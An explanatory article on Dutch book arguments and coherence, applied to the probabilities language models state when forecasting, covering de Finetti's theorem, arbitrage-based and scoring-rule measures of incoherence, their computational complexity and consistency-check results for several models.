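# Dutch books and arbitrage against the stated probabilities of language model agents

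## What is a Dutch book, and when are probabilities coherent?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes one side lose whatever happens. Philosophers of probability have used the idea for about a century to explain what is wrong with inconsistent degrees of confidence. For example, if someone thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely and a dry day is also 60% likely, a shrewd bettor can win money from them whether or not it rains.

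Researchers have recently applied the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. People ask these models how likely a recession, a hurricane or an election result is, and the models respond with numbers. A model that answers many related questions may give numbers that cannot all be right. Some models also work as agents, taking actions such as buying, booking or running code, and the numbers can affect their decisions. A *stated probability* is any number a model gives when asked how likely an event is. The term does not imply that the model believes the number.

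Nobody is sure where the name comes from. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Hájek writes that some people trace it to the canny Dutch merchants and actuaries of the 17th century, but he finds this speculative. Bookmakers call a collection of bets a "book", and by 1955 "dutch book" had appeared in print as their slang for a losing one.

### Betting against a stated probability

A Dutch book is built from contracts that each pay 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. For someone who gives the event a probability of 30%, the fair price is 0.30. A buyer at that price has a 30% chance of gaining 0.70 and a 70% chance of losing 0.30, so the expected gain is zero. The seller's expected gain is also zero, so the person should be willing to buy or sell at 0.30. The stake scales both the price and the payout, so at a stake of 100, the contract costs 30 and pays 100 if the event happens.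 In *La prévision*, de Finetti (1937) identified a person's degrees of belief with prices of this kind.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro two questions in separate chats. It gave a 50% probability that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election, and a 55% probability that a candidate who is not a Democrat would win. An arbitrageur, who bets against stated probabilities to secure a guaranteed profit, could sell the model one contract on each event at the model's own prices and collect 1.05.

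| Outcome | Collected | Paid on "Democrat" | Paid on "not a Democrat" | Arbitrageur's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins | 1.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Someone else wins | 1.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

The arbitrageur does not need to predict the election result. If the election produced no winner, neither contract would pay, and the arbitrageur would keep the whole 1.05.

When the two probabilities add up to less than one, the arbitrageur buys instead of selling. Filbry and colleagues also asked Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, for the probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and got 15%. When they asked for the probability that China would *not* do so, they got 80%. An arbitrageur who buys both contracts pays 0.95 and receives 1 whatever happens.

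The bets in these tests are imaginary and are used to show that two stated probabilities conflict. Doubling the stakes doubles the profit, so the size of the profit means little unless the total stake is fixed.

### The axioms and de Finetti's theorem

The usual rules of probability go back to axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. In words, and for finitely many events, they come to this:

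- No event has a probability below zero.
- An event that is certain to happen has probability one.
- If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

Other familiar rules follow. Exactly one of an event and its opposite must happen, so their probabilities must add up to one. Gemini's election answers broke this rule. An event also cannot be more likely than a broader event that includes it.

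Each probability axiom has a corresponding Dutch book against anyone who violates it. Someone who prices an event at −0.10 will pay 0.10 to anyone who takes a contract on it, and will owe another 1 if the event happens. Someone who prices a certainty at 0.90 will sell for 0.90 a contract that is bound to pay 1. The addition rule is violated if a forecaster gives 20% to a Green win, 30% to a Liberal win and 60% to a win by one of the two. An arbitrageur can then sell the forecaster the contract on "Green or Liberal" for 0.60 and buy the two separate contracts for a total of 0.50. If either party wins, the payout from one of the separate contracts covers what the arbitrageur owes on the combined one, so the arbitrageur keeps the 0.10 difference whatever the result. If the combined contract were cheaper than the two separate ones together, the arbitrageur could profit by reversing the trades.

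These recipes show that breaking an axiom allows a Dutch book. A list of stated probabilities is *coherent* if at least one probability distribution gives every event on the list its stated probability. De Finetti proved the stronger result that, for any finite list of events, the stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them.

An outcome specifies, for every event, whether it happens. For questions about rain in Boston and rain in New York, the four outcomes are rain in both cities, rain only in Boston, rain only in New York, and rain in neither. A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among the outcomes, and the probability of an event is the sum of the shares of the outcomes in which it happens. If pᵢ is the stated probability of event i and bᵢ is the arbitrageur's stake on it, negative when the arbitrageur sells, then the arbitrageur gains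 bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if the event happens and −bᵢpᵢ if it does not. A Dutch book is a choice of stakes for which the arbitrageur's total gain is positive in every outcome.

If the stated probabilities are coherent, some probability distribution yields them all. Each contract is priced at its expected value under that distribution, so the arbitrageur's expected profit is zero on every contract and on any combination of them. A profit that averages zero cannot be positive in every outcome, so there is no Dutch book. Philosophers call this half of the result the converse Dutch book theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955.

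Suppose instead that the stated probabilities are incoherent. A list of n probabilities is a point in n-dimensional space. Each outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens in it and a 0 for every event that does not. The coherent lists are exactly the weighted averages of these outcome points. They form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, called the coherent set. The stated probabilities lie outside this polytope, and a flat plane can always separate a convex shape from a point outside it. The direction perpendicular to that plane, pointing towards the polytope, gives the arbitrageur's stakes. Every outcome point lies further along this direction than the stated probabilities do, and the arbitrageur's profit in each outcome is proportional to the extra distance.

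In the election case, the coherent set is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and Gemini's answers are at (0.50, 0.55), slightly above it. Both numbers have to fall to reach the line, so the stakes are −1 and −1, which means selling one contract of each kind. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) prove both halves of the theorem in a single step using the minimax theorem from game theory. Their proof also gives the size of the largest guaranteed profit.

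The "if and only if" in de Finetti's theorem matters in practice. A model that passes tests of a few chosen rules might still break another rule. But as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, if a set of answers admits no Dutch book, those answers will pass any other test of probabilistic consistency. Asking the model more questions might still reveal an inconsistency.

The tester has to know how the events are logically related, because the list of possible outcomes depends on it. The restriction to finitely many events matters little, since nobody can ask a model infinitely many questions. The theory becomes contentious with infinitely many events. A similar betting argument supports an extra axiom about infinite sums, but de Finetti did not accept that axiom as a constraint on belief.

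### The argument that one ought to be coherent

The theorem relates lists of numbers to lists of bets and implies nothing on its own about what anyone should believe. The Dutch book *argument* uses it to support a further conclusion, that a rational agent's degrees of belief, or credences, ought to be coherent. The argument comes from de Finetti and from Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", which mentions the cunning bettor only in passing.

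Hájek sets out the Dutch book argument in steps. An agent's credences match its betting prices. If those prices break the laws of probability, there is a Dutch book at those prices, so the agent is open to losses whatever happens, and being open to such losses is irrational. Hájek insists that the argument also needs the converse theorem as a premise, which says that there is no Dutch book if the prices obey the laws of probability. Otherwise, coherent agents might be just as exposed. He observes that anyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but this is no reason to keep the rule if those who keep it die too.

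An agent with incoherent probabilities can decline the bets that would guarantee it a loss, and it may never meet a bettor clever enough to offer them. The same incoherence can also bring it a sure gain. If a stranger bought both election contracts *from* Gemini at its stated prices, the stranger would pay 1.05 and get back 1. The Dutch book argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. An agent with incoherent prices will lose if it must quote them and accept any bet at them against an opponent who wants to win, but most believers are not in that position.

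Another objection is that someone can reasonably accept each bet alone but refuse the whole set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a person with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus home. This person might accept either of two bets that cost 2 dollars each, but sensibly refuse to take both. The election book requires both contracts, and each alone looks fair at the stated price. The argument therefore assumes that a package of bets is worth the sum of its parts. Measuring the stakes by their value to the agent instead of in money can fix this, but the argument then depends on a whole theory of preference and loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

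Even a certain loss might show only that incoherent probabilities lose money, not that they are unreasonable as beliefs. Hájek reports the philosopher David Christensen's comparison that if a Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone who violated probability theory, violating it would be foolish, but only because it would provoke the police. A probability that is reasonable on the evidence may also expose someone to a sure loss. Fermat's Last Theorem is a necessary truth, so anyone who gives it less than 100% can be made to lose money for certain, yet 90% may be reasonable for a person who has not heard that a proof exists.

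Defenders such as Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt reply that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency that already exists. Owning both election contracts guarantees a payment of 1. That payment is worth 1, but by Gemini's probabilities it is worth 1.05 when split into two contracts. Ramsey had made the same complaint, that the choices of someone with such probabilities would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". On this reading, it hardly matters whether anyone places the bets or who would profit.

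The reply works well against the point about declining bets and less well elsewhere. The bus passenger can deny having valued one thing twice, because for that passenger two bets together differ from each bet alone, and the person unsure about Fermat has given only one valuation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems about right in concluding that, given idealized assumptions about how credences guide the valuation of bets, a Dutch book reveals a defect in the agent's valuations, but it takes a further argument to show that incoherent credences are irrational in themselves.

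Researchers who test language models can set aside much of this dispute, because they use the theorem and none of the objections disputes it. Ramsey's complaint also applies when nobody is betting. A person who asks Gemini for the probability of a Democratic win is told 50%. Another person asks for the probability that anyone else wins, is told 55%, and infers that the Democrats' chance is 45%. The two people now have different forecasts for the same election.

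### Coherent, calibrated and accurate

Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster gives a probability of 100% that a particular share will go up and 0% that it will more than triple. Every answer fits one probability distribution, which puts all its weight on a single outcome, so no arbitrageur can build a Dutch book against the forecaster. Making money from these forecasts would take knowledge of how markets actually behave, which a Dutch book does not require.

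Accuracy measures how close the stated probabilities come to what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the dogmatic forecaster gives probability 1 to a given share rising by exactly 150% and the share does anything else, the score on that question is (1 − 0)² = 1, the worst possible. Perfect accuracy does guarantee coherence. A forecaster who gave 100% to everything that happened and 0% to everything that did not would be coherent, because the actual outcome is itself one of the corners of the coherent set.

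Calibration does not guarantee coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose the home side wins five of ten football matches. Asked "Will the home side win?", a forecaster answers 50% every time. Asked "Will the home side be victorious?", the forecaster answers 100% for the five matches the home side wins and 0% for the rest. The answers are calibrated under each wording, and also when pooled. But in every match the forecaster has put two prices on the same event, so an arbitrageur can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher.

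Testing for coherence is appealing in large part because, unlike testing for accuracy or calibration, it doesn't require waiting for results. The conflict between Gemini's two election answers was clear more than two years before the vote, and Andrews and Sarkar apply the same kind of test to questions about stock returns ten years ahead.

### How to get a probability out of a model

The simpler of the two main ways to obtain a stated probability is to ask the model to write a number. For their forecasting questions, Filbry and colleagues told each model that it was an expert predictor of future events, asked for the probability that the answer was "Yes", and requested exactly one decimal number between 0 and 1.

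The other way is to read the probability from the model's next-token predictions instead of its written answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A researcher can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability that the next token is "Yes". Filbry and colleagues did this in a guessing game about animals, using models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, and rescaled the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to add up to one. This rescaling makes the probabilities consistent only within a single question, and doesn't constrain the probability of "Yes" when someone asks the opposite question in another chat.

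Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give several reasons for caution about treating either number as the model's belief. The model's software draws a written number at random from the token probabilities, so the same question may get an answer of 70% one time and 80% the next. Asking a hundred times would show the spread of answers, but the spread depends partly on settings the user chooses, such as temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice, but they see no worked-out reason why the spread of answers should reveal a degree of belief.

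Token probabilities avoid the lottery, but they attach to words rather than to the propositions that beliefs are about. If someone asks whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, a model can agree with "Yes", "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and one can add up the probabilities of those words. But the model may also put some probability on "probably" or "unsure", and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of the word "Yes" and a 12% chance of "probably" into one degree of confidence. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

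A more basic question is whether models have credences at all. Keeling and Street find it plausible that they do, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Training teaches a model to imitate human writing, so it may write "75%" because people write such figures in similar contexts. Researchers have trained small auxiliary networks to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true, and these networks do better than chance. This suggests that the model carries information about truth, but does not show that it holds a graded confidence in each proposition.

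This gap is serious for the Dutch book argument because its first premise ties credences to betting prices, but the theorem does not depend on that premise. Andrews and Sarkar explicitly treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense.

Still, answers from separate chats may not belong to a single forecaster. Christensen notes that a husband and wife can hold conflicting opinions, and so be jointly open to a Dutch book, without either being irrational. Two chats that share no memory seem to be in a similar position. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and checking coherence only within that role, since it is unclear why a model playing a meteorologist should agree with the same model playing a gambler. Gemini's two election answers meet that standard because Filbry and colleagues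 used the same instructions in both chats and changed only the question.

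## How is incoherence measured?

Gemini's two election probabilities add up to 105%. A tester can just record this as a violation or can also measure how large it is. Filbry and colleagues report how often a model breaks a rule but not by how much, because raising the stakes can make any guaranteed profit arbitrarily large.

The argument is right about profits in dollars, but it does not apply to profit as a share of the money at stake, which stays the same however large the bets are. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, described two such ratios. They suppose that each side of a bet puts the most it could lose into escrow. On a contract priced at 0.55, the buyer puts up 0.55 and the seller 0.45, which together cover the payout of 1. An arbitrageur who sells Gemini one contract on each election result puts up 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95,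 Gemini puts up 1.05, and the arbitrageur is sure to gain 0.05. The *rate of profit* divides this gain by the arbitrageur's contribution, which gives about 5.3%. The *rate of loss* divides it by Gemini's contribution, which gives about 4.8%. Dividing by the total stake of 2 gives 2.5%.

The choice of divisor can change which bets are best. Schervish and colleagues consider someone who gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 to three events, exactly one of which will happen. An arbitrageur who sells this person all three contracts collects 1.50 and pays out 1, for a sure gain of 0.50. This ties up 1.50 of the arbitrageur's own money, so the rate of profit is one third. Selling only the contracts priced at 0.6 and 0.7 brings a smaller sure gain of 0.30 but ties up only 0.70, which raises the rate to three sevenths. Per unit of total stake, however, selling all three is better (0.50/3 ≈ 0.167,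 against 0.30/2 = 0.15).

### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar divide by the total stake and find the best book with a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. The program needs a list of events, their stated probabilities pᵢ, and the possible outcomes, which Andrews and Sarkar call atoms. An *incidence matrix* M records which events happen in which outcomes: Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it does not. As before, bᵢ is the arbitrageur's stake on event i, negative for a sale. The arbitrage profit is then

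max over stakes with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ].

The sum is the arbitrageur's profit in outcome j, the minimum is the profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest worst-case profit over all choices of stakes. The result is never negative, because the arbitrageur can always stake nothing.

In one example, a model gave probabilities for a share's return on the next trading day, with returns measured in standard deviations of the share's recent returns. It gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The model also answered other questions about the same share, but the best book includes no bets on those.

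| Event | Return from −1 to 0 | Return from 0 to 1 | Any other return | Stated probability | Arbitrageur's trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 | buys 1/3 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 | buys 1/3 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 | sells 1/3 |

The middle columns of the incidence matrix are the ones that matter here. The arbitrageur buys the two narrow contracts for a total of 0.7833/3 ≈ 0.2611 and sells the wide one for 0.8167/3 ≈ 0.2722. If the return lands in either narrow range, the arbitrageur receives a third of a unit on that range's contract and owes a third on the wide one. If it lands elsewhere, no contract pays out. The profit is about 0.011 in every outcome.

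Papers differ in what a positive stake means. For Andrews and Sarkar, it means that the arbitrageur buys, while in the formulas of Filbry and colleagues and of Schervish and colleagues, it means that the party with the incoherent prices buys. The direction of the trades is easy to get wrong. For two wordings of the same question, Filbry and colleagues have the agent buy the cheaper contract and sell the more expensive one, which would earn the agent a sure profit. The agent takes a sure loss if it instead buys the more expensive contract and sells the cheaper one.

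### Profit as a distance

The arbitrage profit also measures how much an incoherent list must change to become coherent. If the list is repaired so that the largest change to any single probability is as small as possible, that change equals the arbitrage profit. In the stock example, raising the probabilities of both narrow ranges by 0.011 and lowering that of the wide one by 0.011 makes the list coherent, and no repair can keep every change below 0.011. Replacing stated probabilities with the nearest coherent ones is called *projection*. If "nearest" is measured by squared differences, projection also improves the Brier score whatever happens.

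The guaranteed profit cannot exceed this distance. Suppose some coherent list of probabilities is within d of the stated probabilities on every event. If bets were priced at the coherent probabilities, every book would have an expected profit of zero under the distribution those probabilities come from. The actual prices differ from the coherent ones by at most d each, and the stakes add up to at most 1, so the expected profit at the actual prices is at most d. A guaranteed profit cannot be larger than the expected profit, so it is also at most d.

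We can show that the arbitrageur can earn the full distance by using a game in which the arbitrageur chooses stakes, an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the outcomes, and the payoff is the arbitrageur's expected profit. If the arbitrageur moves first, the opponent can put all the probability on the worst outcome for those stakes, so the arbitrageur gets the guaranteed profit in the linear program. If the opponent moves first, its distribution gives each event a coherent probability, and the arbitrageur does best by putting the entire stake on the event whose stated probability is furthest from its coherent one. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution that makes this largest gap as small as possible, and the resulting gap is the distance. The minimax theorem implies that the order of moves doesn't matter in a game like this one, where the payoff is linear in each side's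 choice, so the guaranteed profit equals the distance.

This result was known before it was applied to language models. De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, connected the distance measures that AI researchers used with the Dutch-book measures that philosophers used. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives much the same minimax proof as Andrews and Sarkar and credits the idea to these earlier papers.

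Treating incoherence as a distance shows how much arbitrage profit rounding could explain. Andrews and Sarkar told their models to answer to four decimal places. Rounding to four places moves a probability by at most 0.00005, so rounding coherent forecasts cannot create an arbitrage profit above 0.00005. For a model that answers in whole percentages, rounding alone could create a profit of up to 0.005.

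In a negation check, a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite. To sum to 1, the two numbers must change by at least |p + q − 1| in total, so at least one must change by at least half that amount, and changing both by half is enough. The arbitrage profit is therefore |p + q − 1|/2. Gemini's 50% and 55% give 0.05/2 = 0.025. The matching book sells Gemini half a contract on each result, collecting 0.525 and paying out 0.50 whichever result occurs.

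By the same reasoning, if a model gives probabilities p and q to two wordings of one question, an arbitrageur can make a profit of |p − q|/2. Gemini gave 3% to at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% when the same question asked about the death toll reaching four figures. Buying half a contract at the lower price and selling half at the higher price makes 0.035. A book with more contracts puts less of the stake on each, so a mismatch of 0.03 yields a profit of 0.015 in a negation check but 0.01 in a check like the stock example.

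The arbitrage profit depends on which questions the tester asks. Adding a question can raise the profit but never lower it, because the arbitrageur doesn't have to bet on the new answer. A comparison between two models is therefore fair only if both answered the same questions.

More awkwardly, the score depends only on the worst fault. When Andrews and Sarkar combined the questions about one stock with the questions about another, without any question linking the two, the profit was the larger of the two separate profits. A model with fifty unrelated pairs of answers like Gemini's would score 0.025, and so would a model with one such pair and forty-nine coherent ones. The arbitrageur has a limited total stake and gains nothing by spreading it over several equally profitable books. Capping each stake separately would let the profits add up, but then a long list of questions would produce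 a high score even if every fault was mild.

### Letting the prices move

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, keep the profit finite in another way. A bookmaker who never changed its prices would lose without limit, so they replace the bookmaker with an automated market maker, a program that adjusts its price in response to every trade. The model's stated probabilities are the opening prices. A trader who moves the price of a contract from a to b earns ln(b/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. These earnings equal the improvement in the *logarithmic score*, which measures forecasting accuracy as the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

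The arbitrageur moves the prices to whichever values maximize its total gain in the worst outcome. That guaranteed gain is the measure of incoherence.

For a negation check, let F be the stated probability of the event and G that of its opposite. The arbitrageur moves the two prices to r and 1 − r. It gains ln(r/F) + ln(r/(1 − G)) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − F)) + ln((1 − r)/G) if it does not. Raising r increases the gain in one case and reduces it in the other, so the smaller gain is largest when the two are equal. Solving for that point gives

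r = √(F(1 − G)) / [√(F(1 − G)) + √((1 − F)G)],

violation = −2 ln[√(F(1 − G)) + √((1 − F)G)].

For Gemini's election answers, the two square roots are √(0.50 × 0.45) ≈ 0.4743 and √(0.50 × 0.55) ≈ 0.5244. Their sum is about 0.9987, so the violation is about 0.0025. The corrected probability of a Democratic win is 0.4743/0.9987 ≈ 0.475. The arbitrageur sells both contracts, lowering the Democratic price from 0.50 to 0.475 and the other price from 0.55 to 0.525.

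Gemini's 55% for "not a Democrat" implies 45% for a Democrat. The corrected probability, r, is halfway between 0.45 and 0.50 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Here r matches the ordinary average to three decimal places, but the two averages differ more when the probabilities are near 0 or 1.

This profit also measures how far the stated probabilities are from coherent ones. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) sets out the general result for prediction markets: the largest guaranteed profit equals the divergence between the opening prices and the nearest coherent prices. An arbitrageur earns it by moving the market to those prices. With logarithmic scores, this divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected loss in score from using one set of probabilities when another is correct.

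Paleka and colleagues also apply the metric to conditional questions, such as whether Q will happen given that P does. If P does not happen, the bet on that question is void. The formulas for many other checks are unwieldy, so the researchers compute the metric numerically. They move all the prices together so that the arbitrageur's gain rises equally in every outcome, and stop when it can rise no further.

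Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed only if the violation score reaches 0.01, because a model's answers vary from run to run. A model that gives an event a probability of 50% and its opposite 60% would score about 0.01.

Their other metric compares the discrepancy with the random noise of an imaginary forecaster, who runs a separate set of 400 simulations of the future for each question and reports how often the event occurred. This forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite will rarely add up to exactly one. For a negation check, where F is the probability given to an event and G the probability given to its opposite, the metric is |F + G − 1| / √(F(1 − F) + G(1 − G) + 0.001). The 0.001 prevents division by zero. The check fails above 0.129, which the imaginary forecaster would exceed only about 1% of the time. Paleka and colleagues chose the number of simulations,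 which sets how strict the test is, and did not estimate it from the noise in any actual model.

The table shows these measures for the two pairs of answers already discussed, for Gemini's answers about a blockade or quarantine of Taiwan, and for two invented pairs that Paleka and colleagues use for comparison.

| Probabilities of an event and its opposite | Arbitrage profit | Scoring-rule violation | Noise-based violation |
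|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, election: 50% and 55% | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, Taiwan: 15% and 80% | 0.025 | 0.0044 | 0.09 |
| Gemini, Taiwan: 35% and 88% | 0.115 | 0.079 | 0.40 |
| Invented: 50% and 60% | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| Invented: 89% and 1% | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

### Is it better to count or to measure?

Filbry and colleagues would count all five pairs as violations, while Paleka and colleagues would pass the first two. Neither group is mistaken, because they want to know different things. Filbry and colleagues check for coherence before comparing a model's updates with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so they need to know whether the numbers can be read as a probability distribution. By that standard, 105% fails just as 123% does.

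Counting also avoids a choice between measures that disagree. The two invented pairs have the same arbitrage profit, because both totals are off by ten percentage points, but the scoring-rule violation is more than five times as large for the pair with 89% and 1%. Paleka and colleagues find it counterintuitive to treat these errors alike, and their objection is reasonable for rare events. The 89% answer implies an 11% chance of the opposite event, while the other answer puts that chance at 1%. An insurer would care much more about that difference than about whether the chance was 50% or 40%. But someone who bets a fixed amount on each contract would lose the same amount in both cases, so the better measure depends on how the probabilities will be used.

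Counting has a serious weakness, though, as a way to compare models. A model that rounds everything to the nearest 10% will often give two wordings of a question the same probability by luck, while one that answers to four decimal places rarely will, even if its answers are closer together. A count could then rank the more consistent model lower. It would also hide large differences in severity, such as the roughly hundredfold range in average arbitrage profit that Andrews and Sarkar found among fifteen models on questions about stock returns.

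### Why full coherence is hard to check

The linear program solves quickly if the list of outcomes is short. Andrews notes that solving time grows only polynomially with the numbers of events and outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar kept the list short by sorting each day's return into four ranges, so one day has four possible outcomes and four days have 4⁴ = 256. But questions about elections, wars and court rulings do not come sorted this way. With n separate yes-or-no claims, there can be as many as 2ⁿ outcomes, or about a thousand for ten claims and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

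There is probably no general way around this. Finger (2019) explains in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* that checking the coherence of probabilities for logical combinations of claims is the same problem as *probabilistic satisfiability*, which is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that any fast method solves all cases of them.

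Checking coherence is in NP because every coherent list of k probabilities has a short proof that it is coherent. Some distribution over at most k + 1 outcomes gives every statement its stated probability, however many outcomes are possible, and a computer can check the sums. The problem is also as hard as any in NP. If a forecaster gives every statement a probability of 100%, the list is coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together, and deciding that is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* reports that checking coherence remains NP-hard even if each statement joins at most two basic claims with "or", although ordinary satisfiability is easy for such statements.

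These results concern the worst case, and many lists are manageable in practice. Finger describes a method called column generation, which starts with a handful of outcomes instead of all 2ⁿ. At each step, the program searches for another outcome that would help a distribution fit the stated probabilities. It stops when it finds a distribution that fits or when no other outcome helps.

Another approach, considered by Dragonevskiy, limits the arbitrageur to betting on at most k propositions at once, linked by a rule of logic. With k = 2, the arbitrageur can exploit inconsistent probabilities for an event and its opposite, or for two wordings of one question. With k = 3, it can also exploit inconsistencies between a conjunction such as "A and B" and its parts. A hundred propositions contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each group needs only a small linear program. For any fixed k, the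 total work grows polynomially with the number of propositions. The limited arbitrageur's profit equals the largest distance from coherence within any of the groups. This profit never decreases as k rises, and it eventually reaches the full arbitrage profit.

Dragonevskiy proposes measuring how well a model *understands* a vocabulary by the largest k at which this profit stays small. But coherence seems insufficient for understanding. A forecaster who is certain that every share will rise 150% can be coherent, and the definition would then count them as understanding the stock market perfectly. The limit on k is still useful for describing most tests of language models, which check a few chosen rules on two, three or four questions at a time.

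An example that Finger uses for another purpose shows how much such tests can miss. A doctor believes that every patient with a certain disease carries at least two of three genes, and studies show that each gene is present in 60% of patients. The belief and the studies cannot both be right, because the belief requires an average of at least two genes per patient and the studies imply an average of 1.8. The doctor therefore gives 60% to each single gene and 100% to each of the three statements like "this patient has gene 1 or gene 2". An arbitrageur buys the three single-gene contracts from the doctor for 1.80, sells the doctor the three "or" contracts for 3.00, and gains at least 0.20 whichever genes a patient carries, or about 0.033 per unit of total stake. But any five of the six probabilities are coherent, so an arbitrageur limited to five of the contracts could not guarantee a profit.

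## Which rules of probability do language models break?

Researchers usually test language models on one rule at a time, asking the related questions in separate chats. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this method to forecasts. Each check asks logically related questions and tests whether the answers are consistent with that relation. In the negation check, for example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both since replaced, failed even simple checks like this one on one-sentence forecasting questions.

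### Ten checks on the same models

Paleka and colleagues extended the method to ten checks and thousands of question sets. They took more than 500 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and kept the 242 that passed a screen for clarity by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A language model also wrote questions from news articles. Articles mostly report things that happened, so nearly all the answers would have been "yes". To balance the answers, the model swapped in other people, places or organizations. A model with internet access then looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5%. Every event took place after the tested models' training data ended.

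GPT-4o turned these base questions into sets, for instance by writing the opposite of a question or joining two questions with "and". Joining questions at random can produce nonsense, such as a question about the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model scored 2,000 combinations for relevance and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check. Another model call rejected any set whose questions did not have the intended logical relation.

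The forecasters were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. Some answered both with and without instructions to reason step by step. Each forecaster answered 500 question sets per check, except o1-preview, which answered 50 because of its cost. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

The table gives the results for o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. P(A) is the stated probability of A, and a set fails if its scoring-rule violation reaches 0.01.

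| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Failures on market questions | Failures on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 56% | 53% |
| Ordering | P(A) ≤ P(B), where A implies B | 27% | 18% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 48% | 48% |
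| And plus or | P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) | 65% | 57% |
| Split or | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Two-step conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 30% | 54% |
| Average over a condition | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 45% |

Long reasoning did not make these forecasts coherent. The more recent Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B also reasoned before giving the conflicting election and Taiwan forecasts discussed earlier.

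The rows are hard to compare because some rules are easier to satisfy by accident. Two numbers picked at random are almost never equal, but they are in the right order half the time. The low failure rate for ordering is therefore weak evidence that o1-mini handled ordering better than paraphrase.

The "and" and "or" checks make a fairer comparison because, for any probabilities of A and B, they allow equally wide ranges of answers. If A has a probability of 30% and B has 20%, "A and B" can be anything from 0% to 20%, and "A or B" anything from 30% to 50%. Yet o1-mini failed the "or" check about twice as often as the "and" check. A forecaster that gave low probabilities to all compound questions would show this pattern, since an answer of 15% to both questions passes the "and" check and fails the "or" check. The failure rates alone cannot show whether o1-mini did this.

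### Negation

o1-mini's average violation of the negation rule was 0.07 on the market questions. A forecaster who gave an event a probability of 50% and its opposite 75% would get the same score, so rounding does not explain most of the violation.

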